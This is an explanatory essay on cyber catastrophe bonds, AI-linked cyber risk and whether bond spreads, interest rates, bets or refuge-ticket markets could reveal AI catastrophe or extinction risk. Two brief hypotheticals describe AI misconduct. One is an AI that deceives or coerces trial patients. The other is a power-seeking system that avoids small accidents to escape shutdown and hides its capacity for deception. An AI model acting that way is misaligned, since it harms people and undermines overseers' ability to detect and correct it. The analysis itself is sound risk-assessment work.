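The approximate figures follow from averages and multiples that Artemis reports. The rating agency AM Best put the cyber catastrophe bond market at $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, up from $785 million a year earlier. That total is probably too high because it still includes the four bonds from late 2023, which ran for two years. Without them, the market is at most about $820 million, or 1.2% of all catastrophe bonds.

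Almost a year then passed without a new tradable cyber bond. Hannover Re renewed its Cumulus Re cloud-outage bond, apparently as a private deal, but Evans reported in September 2026 that no sponsor had yet sold a Rule 144A cyber bond that year. Willard (2026) reports in *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge* that S&P blamed the market's small size on ample traditional reinsurance. Evans (2026) reports in *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* that Beazley launched the bond on November 23. As of early December, no final price appears to be public.

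The bonds supply a very small share of all cyber cover. Insurers collected about $15 billion in cyber premiums in 2023, by Pain's figures. S&P estimates in Artemis' *Cyber ILS still an effective alternative capital solution for large-scale, systemic risk* that they passed on about 44% of their premiums to reinsurers in 2024. At that rate, they would spend roughly $6.6 billion a year on reinsurance. If investors receive about 10% a year on $820 million of bonds, they collect $82 million, a little over 1% of that spending. The bonds' share of cover against extreme events must be larger, because much of the reinsurance also pays for everyday claims. Still, Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. The price of a cyber bond therefore reflects only the most extreme part of the small fraction of losses that is insured.

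### How much of the price was novelty

Investors often demand extra spread, called a novelty premium, for an unfamiliar risk. This premium is hard to measure because it is whatever spread remains after accounting for everything else.

AM Best sees signs that the novelty premium on cyber bonds has shrunk. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports that the agency found multiples of 10.5 to 11.3 on the bonds Beazley issued in 2024 and 5.1 to 8.5 on the three tranches of late 2025. Chubb's multiple fell from 6.7 to 5.4, even though AM Best would have expected cover for a whole year's losses to cost more per unit of risk. Chubb's deal also priced at the low end of the range it had offered investors (*Chubb secures first aggregate cyber cat bond*, 2025).

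Beazley's average multiple fell by 36%, partly because the 2025 deal included a tranche with an expected loss of about 2.1%, riskier than anything Beazley had sold in 2024. Riskier bonds usually have lower multiples. Between two bonds of similar risk, the last one of 2024 (expected loss 0.93%) and the safest tranche of 2025 (0.82%), the multiple fell by a quarter, from 11.3 to 8.5.

Lane's formula from 1999 and 2000 implies a spread of about 6% for both these bonds. Beazley paid over 4 percentage points more than that in 2024 and about 1 point more in 2025. By this measure, most of the extra charge had disappeared by 2025, but Lane's data came from a period when hurricane bonds were also fairly new.

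Gallagher Securities goes further, saying the "innovation premium" has disappeared. Its view should be treated with some caution, because it was the sole structuring agent for Beazley's bonds and earns more if other insurers decide that cyber bonds have become cheap. In the same report, Gallagher Re's cyber team wrote only that the premium was "steadily eroding" (Artemis, *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*).

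AM Best doubts that the novelty premium has gone completely, since property catastrophe bonds had an average multiple of only 2.97 in 2025. That comparison exaggerates the gap if the property bonds were riskier on average, but Artemis finds that cyber bonds also pay more than property bonds with similar expected losses. Cyber bonds therefore still carry an extra charge, and AM Best has the stronger case if "novelty premium" means any extra charge at all.

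Some of that charge may have nothing to do with novelty, however, and could remain even after investors become familiar with cyber risk. The investment firm Icosa stayed out of the early cyber bonds mainly because it feared they would tie its portfolio to financial markets again. Pain found the same caution among other investors, since one incident could hit many companies and lower the prices of many assets. Cyber bonds are also hard to sell. Fund managers told Johansmeyer, for *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital*, that liquidity would be crucial to investing much more.

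Investors may also disbelieve the model. Dividing the 10.5% spread on Beazley's last 2024 bond by the property multiple of 2.97 gives an expected loss of 3.5%, nearly four times the modelled 0.93%. An investor who believed the higher figure would have asked for the same spread with no extra premium for novelty. Because such losses are rare, a few years of data cannot show which estimate was right.

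The early cyber deals make Reti and Weil's multiples of 4 to 6 look somewhat optimistic for a first AI bond. At a multiple of 10, their expected loss of 2% would mean a spread of 20%, and the developers' $50 million a year would buy only $250 million of cover. But Chubb's first bond sold at a multiple of 6.7, so a new risk doesn't always start at 10.

### Learning or cheap capital

The lower price investors charged in 2025 should be a better guide to the danger if it fell because they understood cyber risk better, but not necessarily if it fell because they had too much money to invest.

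There is some evidence that investors are learning about cyber risk. AM Best suggests that Beazley and Chubb lowered their costs by telling investors more about their cyber policies, models and pricing, and adds that new sponsors might not get the same terms. Two modelling firms, Moody's RMS and CyberCube, analysed Beazley's 2025 deal, which gave investors a second opinion.

Investors had learned almost nothing from the loss record, however. Two years without a payout are about 98% likely if the yearly chance of one is 1.2%, as the modelling firm estimated for Beazley's last 2024 bond, and still about 90% likely if it is 5%. Even so, some investors were waiting for the first bonds to mature before buying more, according to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers. A bond that matures on schedule does at least show that the contract works and that investors are repaid on time.

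Cheap capital is a stronger explanation for the fall in cyber multiples. Artemis estimates that multiples on new cyber bonds fell by around 30% between 2024 and late 2025, and Gallagher's figure for the whole catastrophe bond market over roughly the same period is also about 30%. Growing familiarity is unlikely to explain the market-wide fall, because investors already knew risks such as Florida hurricanes well. Most of the fall in cyber multiples could therefore have happened even if investors had learned nothing about cyber risk.

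One episode does not fit this explanation. In the spring and summer of 2024, spreads on most catastrophe bonds widened, but the investment firm Plenum observed that every cyber bond was trading above face value. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond prices hold-up, showing investor demand* reports that Plenum had bought some of them because it thought their spreads might include a novelty premium. Competition would normally remove such a premium through purchases like these. A few investors decide that the market is overcharging for a risk and buy the bonds, which raises the price until the premium is gone. These investors need enough knowledge to trust their judgement and enough money to act on it, so learning and competition are hard to separate here.

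Both probably played a part, but between 2024 and 2025 cheap capital seems to have done most of the work.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The first serious test of the bonds came on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update. It disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CyberCube (2024) estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion and thought the outage could be the largest single loss in the history of dedicated cyber insurance.

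Artemis' *CrowdStrike outage* found no notable changes in cyber bond prices on the brokers' price sheets it saw the Monday after the outage. This is weak evidence that prices held steady, because the brokers had prepared those sheets on Friday, the day of the outage. Artemis also doubted that anyone could have sold a cyber bond that day, given how nervous the market was, so there may have been no buyers at the listed prices.

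Many investors weren't sure what their bonds covered. Some told Artemis they had assumed that only malicious attacks were covered, but the bonds could also cover losses from software errors. In a quick reader poll, 55% said the outage might threaten the bonds but that they needed more information, and 22% saw no threat. If most holders cannot yet tell whether a bond covers an event, an unchanged price does not mean they have judged the event harmless.

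Later evidence was more reassuring. Some weeks after the outage, the investment firm Twelve Capital had seen no significant price movements and thought the outage unlikely to cause losses, according to Artemis' *CrowdStrike shows specialised knowledge essential for cyber cat bond investing*. The loss estimates support this view. Swiss Re's bond, for example, would start to pay only when US industry losses reached $9 billion, six times CyberCube's highest estimate of global losses from the outage.

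Neither the steady trading prices nor the price of Beazley's next bond gives much evidence that the outage led investors to think larger outages were more likely. The new bond did sell at a multiple of 11.3, slightly above the earlier ones, and at the top of the price range Beazley had offered. But it covered rarer losses than the earlier bonds, which normally means a higher multiple. Artemis also reports that the deal had more than doubled in size before the sale, so Beazley may have paid more to attract more money.

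### Claude Mythos and the attacks of 2026

At the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Washington in April 2026, finance ministers, central bankers and regulators urgently discussed Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model. Healy, McCoy and Hopkins (2026), in *Claude Mythos, silent AI and the insurance industry’s next inflection point*, write that governments were already treating the model as a possible systemic cyber risk. It can find software vulnerabilities on its own, faster and on a larger scale than human teams. Currat and colleagues think such models could raise or lower cyber risk, depending on whether attackers or defenders make better use of them.

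An AI bond's price would have to reflect this kind of news, but there is little data on how cyber bond investors responded. Beazley and Chubb had sold their bonds four months earlier, and nobody sold another tradable one before Beazley's launch in November, so any reaction could appear only in trading prices. Those prices are hard to find for 2026 because brokers circulate them privately. Artemis published none even when it described the 2024 price sheets.

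In July 2026, Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds should be fairly well protected when more advanced models become widely available, because the bonds cover single events and have high attachment points (reported in Willard 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). Man Group isn't a neutral observer, since it had promoted cyber a year earlier as a future "third peak peril" for the catastrophe bond market, but its argument is clearly right for one kind of AI-assisted attack.

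One tranche of Beazley's 2025 deal starts to pay when a single event costs $600 million, according to Artemis' *Beazley targets $200m PoleStar Re 2026-1 cyber catastrophe bond*. If criminals with AI tools carried out 20 separate attacks in a year, and each cost an insurer $50 million, the insurer would lose $1 billion, far more than in a normal year. A bond with this trigger would still pay nothing, because each attack falls below $600 million. Its investors could therefore have no reason to sell, even if AI-assisted crime multiplied.

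The argument is much weaker if an AI system finds a flaw in software that thousands of insured companies use. Attackers could then hit all of them within days, and the insurer might count the claims as a single event. Currat and colleagues list widely exploited vulnerabilities among the disasters that could produce claims on many policies at once, and warn that frontier models can expose such weaknesses. A high attachment point protects investors from ordinary attacks, but these models could also raise the chance of an attack large enough to reach it.

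The price of a cyber catastrophe bond also depends on how investors expect disputes over what counts as one event to be resolved. If one group uses the same AI agent to attack a thousand companies through different flaws, an insurer could argue that this is one event, while investors could argue that it is a thousand. Such disputes are likely to become more common as attackers automate more of their work.

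AI-assisted attacks became more common in the autumn of 2026, but the most relevant news for bondholders that season may have been an outage. In November, Euler ILS Partners expected a failure of Microsoft 365 to cause insured losses of $100 million to $1 billion. That was well below the level at which cyber bonds start to pay, according to *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026). Beazley's losses would have reached $600 million only if it had borne 60% of the highest estimate. The outage therefore gave bondholders little reason to worry, but it is not evidence of whether AI had made a much larger event more likely.

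Ordinary cyber insurance shows that prices can fall while the threat grows. The security company CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks during 2025, a figure Currat and colleagues cite. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* also says that AI and geopolitical tension are steadily adding to claims pressure. Yet cyber insurance has become cheaper and easier to get because insurers are competing for customers.

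### Why a calm price may say little about AI

Even if investors came to believe that AI had made a catastrophe much more likely, the price of a cyber bond might hardly move. For example, the safest tranche of Beazley's 2025 deal has a spread of 7% and an expected loss of 0.82%. With a year left and collateral earning 4%, it would pay an investor $111 per $100 of principal if no disaster happened.

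Now suppose investors decide that AI has doubled the expected loss to 1.64%. If they ask only for the additional expected loss, they want a spread of 7.82%, and the price falls from $100 to

$111 ÷ 1.1182 ≈ $99.27.

A change of 73 cents would be easy to miss in a bond that rarely trades. If spreads across the catastrophe bond market fell by one percentage point at the same time, investors would want only 6.82%. The bond would then trade at about $100.16, a slight rise in price even though the danger had doubled.

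If investors instead insisted on keeping the multiple at 8.5, they would want a spread of about 14%, and the price would fall much further, to about $94. The same change in beliefs can move the price by less than $1 or by about $6, depending on how investors adjust the rest of their charge. Anyone estimating the new probability from the price would have to know which adjustment they had made.

Cyber catastrophe bonds do not cover some AI risks. Most cyber policies exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, so even a perfectly informed investor might have no reason to sell the bonds after the release of a model that could shut down a power grid.

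Chubb's 2025 bond is probably a better gauge of a gradual rise in AI-assisted crime, because it adds up losses over a year. A bond of this kind could pay out in the example of the 20 attacks, even though no single attack was large, depending on which losses the contract counts. But there is only one such bond, and its issue price predates Mythos.

Beazley's new bond should offer the first sale price since then. If it again covers Beazley's losses between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, an observer could check whether the modelling firm still puts the expected loss at 0.82%. A higher figure could mean that the firm thinks AI has made attacks worse, or merely that Beazley has more customers. The observer could also compare the bond's spread with those of other catastrophe bonds. If those spreads have fallen by a fifth since the last deal, a tranche with unchanged risk should pay about 5.6%. A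 spread of 7%, the same as in the last deal, would then mean that investors had become more worried about cyber risk relative to other catastrophe risks.

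## Why the price leaves out extinction

Cyber bonds omit attacks on power grids because the underlying policies exclude them. A different contract could cover those attacks, but rewriting the contract wouldn't make the price reflect the risk of human extinction. Investors have no reason to charge for losing money in a world where nobody survives to spend it, so a bond's spread can be almost the same whether they consider extinction impossible or fairly likely.

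### The return investors would require

Suppose a one-year AI bond loses its whole principal if a catastrophe happens. Let p_c be the yearly chance of a survivable catastrophe, after which investors, courts and payment systems still function, and let p_x be the yearly chance of extinction. As in Papyshev and colleagues' model, the safe asset returns r and the bond returns R, both including the original capital. The investor is risk-neutral but values money only if they survive.

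The safe asset provides usable money with probability 1 − p_x, so it is worth r(1 − p_x) on average. The bond provides usable money only if neither disaster happens, so it is worth R(1 − p_x − p_c). The investor is indifferent between them when

R = r(1 − p_x) ÷ (1 − p_x − p_c).

The table shows how far R must exceed r, as a percentage of r, when p_c is 1%. The last column is for an imaginary investor who could still use money after everyone else had died.

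| Yearly chance of extinction | Investor who values money only if alive | Investor who could still use money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 1.06% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 1.27% | 26.6% |

With r = 1.04, raising the chance of extinction from zero to 5% a year would increase the spread from 1.05 to 1.11 percentage points. No observer could detect a change that small. The spread rises because the price reflects the chance of a survivable catastrophe given that humanity survives the year, which increases from 1% to 1% ÷ 95% ≈ 1.05%.

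The spread can fall as the outlook gets worse. Suppose investors put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% a year and at first think people would survive it. If they then conclude that half of such catastrophes would kill everyone, p_c and p_x are both 0.5%, and the required excess return drops from 1.01% to 0.50% of r.

This result holds even if the investor is not risk-neutral. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that the price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on beliefs about worlds in which money still has value. This applies to a catastrophe bond and a government bond with the same maturity.

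The developer sponsoring the bond has no reason to pay for extinction cover either, because the money would arrive after everyone was dead. If a bond paid out only on extinction, investors would accept the safe return and the developer would offer nothing more, so the bond's spread would be zero at any probability of extinction below 100%.

A developer may stop wanting more cover well before that point. A company with $50 billion of assets can lose at most $50 billion, whether it owes its victims $60 billion or $6 trillion. Trout lists this problem, known as judgment-proofness, among the reasons firms take too little care. Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer, which would then have no financial reason to care about further harm. Governments can pay for much larger disasters, but Trout (2024)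 notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that they too are judgment-proof against existential risks.

### Interest rates as a signal

The spread leaves out extinction because the safe asset becomes worthless in the same worlds as the bond. The risk could appear in the safe return itself, however. Suppose savers lend only if they expect to get back, on average, $1.01 of usable money for each dollar. If extinction is impossible, they accept an interest rate of 1%. If it has a 5% chance of happening within the year, they require

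1.01 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.063,

or an interest rate of 6.3%. The AI bond's total yield would rise from about 2.0% to 7.4%, but almost all of the increase would come from the interest rate on its collateral.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using interest rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. They consider two versions of it: aligned AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and unaligned AI that causes extinction. Both should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, and people who expect to die have less reason to save. In the simplest model,

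real interest rate = ρ + g ÷ σ,

where ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Extinction risk works like an increase in ρ.

Most of their new evidence concerns growth. They find that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They find a similar link using surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, and using bursts of valuable patents to identify changes in expected growth. For the effect of mortality risk on saving, they rely on earlier studies. None of this evidence can test how markets respond to a real chance of extinction.

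In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. A government could not take reassurance from low rates without first deciding which explanation was right.

High rates would be just as hard to interpret. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, shows that "doom" and "bliss" (a world so rich that money no longer matters) have identical effects on asset prices. In Chow and colleagues' simple model, even an ordinary boom could be mistaken for danger, because with σ = 1, five extra points of growth raise the real rate as much as five extra points on ρ.

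Economists also disagree about whether faster growth would raise rates at all. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so its effect on rates is unclear. Chow and colleagues themselves acknowledge that if AI makes future income more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. They also note that even very rapid growth might leave rates unchanged if people care mainly about how their spending compares with everyone else's, or if new products keep extra money as useful as before. In both of those cases, extinction risk would still raise rates.

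The economist Caleb Maresca has published models in which AI moves interest rates in opposite directions. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households race to build up wealth because the rich will control more of the AI labour that replaces workers. The race raises interest rates to between 10% and 16%, even with no risk of extinction. In a later paper, which Blockworks quotes, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. An observer would need to know which model was closer to the truth before inferring anything about extinction from interest rates.

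#### What rates have done

Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had mainly feared that faster progress would lead to extinction, yields should have risen.

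The declines were concentrated around 17 releases after which the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved to an earlier arrival date for general AI. In a simple model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points, lowered their expected consumption growth by 0.049 points, or some of both. If only the chance of doom or bliss changed, it fell by a total of 2.93 points over 30 releases. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of about 3%, or roughly one in four over a decade, unless other news kept raising it. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these figures may seem surprisingly large.

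The price-ratio result is a partial test of whether extinction risk explains the fall in yields. Ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds both become worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction alone would leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did move at longer maturities, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, possibly inflation. Other explanations for the fall in yields include a shift of wealth towards people who save more, and hopes that AI will improve the government's finances.

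Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, examine the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of the US rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Yet in the three-day windows around AI news, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and news from the Federal Reserve explained none of it. They call the rise a puzzle. Their study also uses model releases as AI news, so it is not fully independent of Andrews and Farboodi's, but it shows how easily an observer could go wrong by treating the one-point rise as a 1% yearly chance of extinction.

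#### A bet that works like a loan

Private bets can isolate extinction risk better than government bonds can. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), the economist Bryan Caplan describes paying Greg Colburn $250. If the world has not ended by January 1, 2030, Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation. Colburn, the pessimist, gets the money while he can still use it, whereas the sponsor of a catastrophe bond gets money only after the catastrophe.

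Doubling the money in less than four years means a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. Assuming Colburn was neutral to risk and could otherwise borrow at 2%, the bet would make financial sense only if he put the chance of extinction at about 14% a year or more. Caplan made a similar bet with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, but over 12 years. Its terms imply a real rate of about 6% and a yearly chance of extinction of at least 4%.

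Both bets are too small to count as market prices, and people may accept such bets partly for publicity. A large market would need lenders who trusted pessimists to repay after the deadline. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. Pessimists may not fully believe their forecasts, or they may avoid debt because even someone who is 80% sure of doom has, by their own estimate, a 20% chance of surviving and having to repay it.

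### When people survive but institutions do not

Some disasters could leave many people alive but destroy the institutions that give a bond its value. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, describes how such a collapse might spread. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe might accept one when his life is at stake. Others would then expect to get away with theft, and people would stop making investments that someone might steal. They might also stop trusting bank accounts and paper money.

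The effect on a bond's price depends on which institution fails. If the courts and the calculation agent stop working, the collateral could stay locked in its account. Investors would charge for that risk, even though the sponsor would receive no money from the bond if it happened. If borrowers default on the money-market instruments in the account, investors lose principal and the sponsor loses cover, even if the disaster never meets the trigger. A currency collapse affects the price much as extinction does, because investors lose little by giving up their principal when the same dollars in a bank would buy almost nothing.

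A worse disaster can thus add less to the spread. Suppose a catastrophe makes survivors so poor that an extra dollar is worth three times as much to them as usual. A 1% yearly chance of it adds about three percentage points to the spread. If prices also rise thirtyfold, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them as usual, so the same 1% chance adds about 0.1 points.

#### How much mass death investors have priced

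Extreme mortality bonds cover life insurers and reinsurers against a sharp rise in deaths. The reinsurer Swiss Re sponsored the first one, Vita Capital, in December 2003. Investors supplied $400 million in return for a spread of 1.35 percentage points a year. They would start to lose principal if an index of death rates in the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Switzerland rose to 130% of its 2002 level, and lose all of it at 150%.

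A 30% rise in deaths would be terrible by ordinary standards. In the first year of Covid-19, US deaths rose by about 19%. But slightly less than 1% of a rich country's population dies in a normal year, so investors would have lost their whole investment once extra deaths reached about half a percent of the population. A pandemic that killed 1% would cost them no more than one that killed half of humanity. The spread covers the chance that deaths cross the first threshold and move towards the second, and includes no separate price for anything worse.

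### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposes an asset that would keep its value until very close to human extinction, a ticket to a disaster shelter. The shelter, perhaps in a mine, would have years of food and power and house forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. A ticket would give its holder one of the amateur places for a set period. People would trade tickets years in advance, and the price should rise when a disaster seems more likely.

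Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates and people's wealth. Hanson's later design, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, therefore pairs each refuge with an equally basic resort that offers little protection. The main indicator is the number of resort tickets that traders would exchange for one refuge ticket. The refuges might be fairly cheap to build. Hanson cites a $2 million shelter that could support 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

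Suppose a resort ticket costs $1,000, the chance of a disaster during the stay is 0.01%, and the refuge would raise a guest's chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points. A buyer who values survival at $10 million would pay an extra

0.01% × 50% × $10 million = $500.

The refuge ticket would cost $1,500, 1.5 times the price of a resort ticket. But the same ratio would result if the disaster were twice as likely and the refuge half as effective. This matters for AI because a hostile system might search for survivors. If buyers thought a refuge offered no protection against such a system, the ratio would stay near 1 no matter how likely they thought an attack was.

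Conditional tickets would be more useful to a government. Hanson suggests tickets that are valid only if, for example, a geoengineering programme goes ahead, and others that are valid only if it doesn't. A higher ratio with the programme than without it would suggest that traders thought the programme dangerous. The government wouldn't have to convert the ratio into a probability, as long as the refuge would work about equally well in both cases. But governments might start such a programme only in an emergency, and traders would then demand more protection because of the emergency.

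One commenter on the original proposal argued that those in power would confiscate the tickets just when they became valuable. Hanson replied in the later post that prices remain useful if traders see a substantial chance that the refuge will honour its tickets. Confiscation would distort a comparison between policies only if it were more likely under one policy than the other.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises a more serious objection. Traders who greatly overestimate the chance of extinction gradually lose money, but those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, so the market would tend to reward complacency. The post suggests betting instead on survivable near misses, such as biotechnology accidents or conventional wars involving nuclear powers. These happen more often, so overly optimistic traders would sometimes lose money too.

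### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts make AI developers pay for near misses. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the harm reveals that it released a system it could not trust. If releasing the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would also pay a millionth of the value of humanity's survival in punitive damages.

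At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A millionth of that is $80 billion. Each plaintiff's share would be

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A).

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, here $80 billion. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. E_P measures how strongly preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury correlates with reducing the larger risk, and E_A is its average across all injuries. A patient whose C_P is 5% of C_T and whose E_P equals E_A would receive $4 billion.

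Weil suggests estimating N by listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. The jury would have to judge the risk from what the developer knew, or should have known, before the accident.

A catastrophe bond could in principle cover punitive damages, although some US states, including California and New York, do not allow insurance against them. Suppose a near miss has a 1% chance of happening each year and causes $100 million of ordinary harm, and a bond pays out in full if a court awards more than $500 million. Compensation for the ordinary harm would not trigger the bond, but if punitive damages raised the award above $500 million, investors would face a 1% chance each year of losing their entire principal, and the spread would rise.

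But the spread would not measure the chance of extinction. If the jury put that chance at one in 100 million, punitive damages would be $800 million and the bond would pay out in full, as it would if the jury put the chance at one in a thousand. Investors would need to estimate how often near misses happen and whether juries award large sums, but they could almost ignore the chance of extinction itself. Bonds with much higher thresholds would depend more on the jury's estimate, up to the point where the award bankrupts the developer.

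Trout has four objections to the proposal itself. It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the US Constitution's Due Process Clause. Suitable near misses may be hard to find. Courts would probably estimate a near miss's connection to extinction inconsistently and without all the available information. Finally, the signal to developers would be so indirect that they might spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

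Weil concedes part of the second objection. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, he writes that liability struggles with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that developers might eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk, so he wants the formula to give heavy weight to injuries whose prevention also reduces that risk. If developers eliminated only the warning shots, the bond's spread would fall while the chance of extinction stayed the same.

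### Extrapolating from smaller losses

An observer could also try to estimate the worst risks from the prices of bonds on smaller ones. Suppose AI bonds at two loss levels imply a 2% yearly chance of damage above $10 billion and a 0.4% chance of damage above $100 billion. The chance falls by a factor of five when the loss rises tenfold. If this pattern continues, losses follow a power law:

P(loss > s) = k × s^(−α), with α = log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70.

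The middle column of the table continues the pattern up to $100 trillion, which is somewhat less than the world's yearly output. The other columns show what happens if the chance of damage above $100 billion is slightly lower or higher.

| Damage above | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.045% | 0.08% | 0.125% |
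| $10 trillion | 0.007% | 0.016% | 0.031% |
| $100 trillion | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.008% |

The chance at $100 trillion depends on the fourth power of the chance at $100 billion, because the $100 billion figure sets both the starting point and the slope over the next three steps. An uncertainty of a tenth of a percentage point in either direction at $100 billion therefore becomes an almost eightfold range at $100 trillion. The different ways of converting a 12% spread described earlier gave probabilities that varied by a factor of three. If the 2% figure stayed the same, a threefold range at $100 billion would become an 81-fold range at $100 trillion.

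Using one multiple for both bonds would overstate the chance of extreme damage. Under Lane's formula for the risk load, an all-or-nothing bond with a 2% chance of loss has a spread of about 9.9%, and one with a 0.4% chance has a spread of about 4.0%. An observer who divided both spreads by five would get the first probability right but estimate the second at 0.8% instead of 0.4%. The extrapolated chance of damage above $100 trillion would then be about 0.05%, or 16 times too high.

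The answer also depends on which losses the observer counts. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, erase several trillion dollars of economic output. That event would belong in the second row of the table if measured by direct damage and in the third if measured by lost output.

Data on other disasters do little to narrow the range. Hanson's 2007 survey lists α for deaths as 0.41 in wars and 1.4 in terrorist attacks. If these values also apply to money, a 0.4% chance of damage above $100 billion implies that the chance of damage above $100 trillion is about 0.024% if AI disasters resemble wars and 0.000025% if they resemble terrorist attacks. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could plausibly belong to either group.

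The power law may also be wrong. In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, Hanson takes a formula that the economists Pindyck and Wang fitted to financial prices. It implies a 57% chance that a sudden shock will destroy at least 15% of capital within fifty years. When Hanson extends it to larger shocks, the chance of losing more than half of all capital within two centuries is 1.6 in 100,000, and the chance of losing at least 80% is one in a hundred trillion. That last figure comes from the shape of the curve, since investors have almost certainly never considered odds that small.

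Extinction may not lie on any such curve. Hanson notes that the data behind these power laws include no event that killed most of humanity, so extending them to that range is a guess. As a reference point, he suggests that humanity would need about a hundred survivors living close together to recover. A disaster slightly stronger than one that kills most people could kill everyone if people differ little in their ability to survive it, but if they differ a lot, a few would probably survive even a much stronger one. The price of a bond on $100 billion of damage doesn't indicate how much they differ.

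Extinction may also have different causes from smaller losses. A $10 billion loss might come from criminals using an AI system that does what they ask, while extinction might come from a system that its developers can no longer control. Better safeguards against criminals would make the $10 billion loss less likely but might not change the risk of extinction. A system that planned to seize power might avoid causing small accidents, because they would lead its developers to shut it down. Bonds on smaller losses would then become cheaper to issue as the system became more capable of deception.

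Even a complete set of bonds, one for every loss level, would price only survivable losses, because each price would reflect only the outcomes in which investors live to spend the money.

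## Few sponsors, few investors and unequal information

Even for survivable disasters, the accuracy of a bond's price depends on what investors know. Suppose an investor discovers that a developer protects its models badly and concludes that the yearly chance of a disaster is 4%, when other investors assume 2%. The investor sells, the price falls, and everyone can see that someone has become more worried. But this requires that the developer has sold bonds, that the investor had a reason to study its security, and that somebody is willing to buy. Each of these conditions could be hard to meet in an AI bond market.

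### Why developers might not want cover

Reti and Weil name five developers that might take part. If each kept one three-year bond in circulation, there would be five sales every three years. At that rate, it would take more than two centuries to produce 356 tranches, the number in Braun's pricing study.

It isn't clear that even these five would want to buy protection. Reti and Weil argue that developers already face lawsuits over wrongful deaths and may want protection from large losses before courts settle how far they are liable. But the protection is expensive. A developer with $100 million of cover, a 10% spread and an expected loss of 2% pays $10 million a year and gets back $2 million on average. An insurer accepts such terms because one hurricane could ruin it. Trout treats large firms as typically risk-neutral and explains their insurance purchases partly by the services that come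 with a policy, such as loss prevention and claims handling. A bond doesn't include these services.

Limited liability weakens the motive further, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Trout used company finances from 2025 to assess which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, while smaller start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. A $100 million bond would hardly change these outcomes. If a start-up went bankrupt anyway, the payout would go to its victims and other creditors, so its owners would have paid premiums for other people's benefit. The bond would be most useful for a loss of a few hundred million dollars, which could badly hurt a start-up without destroying it.

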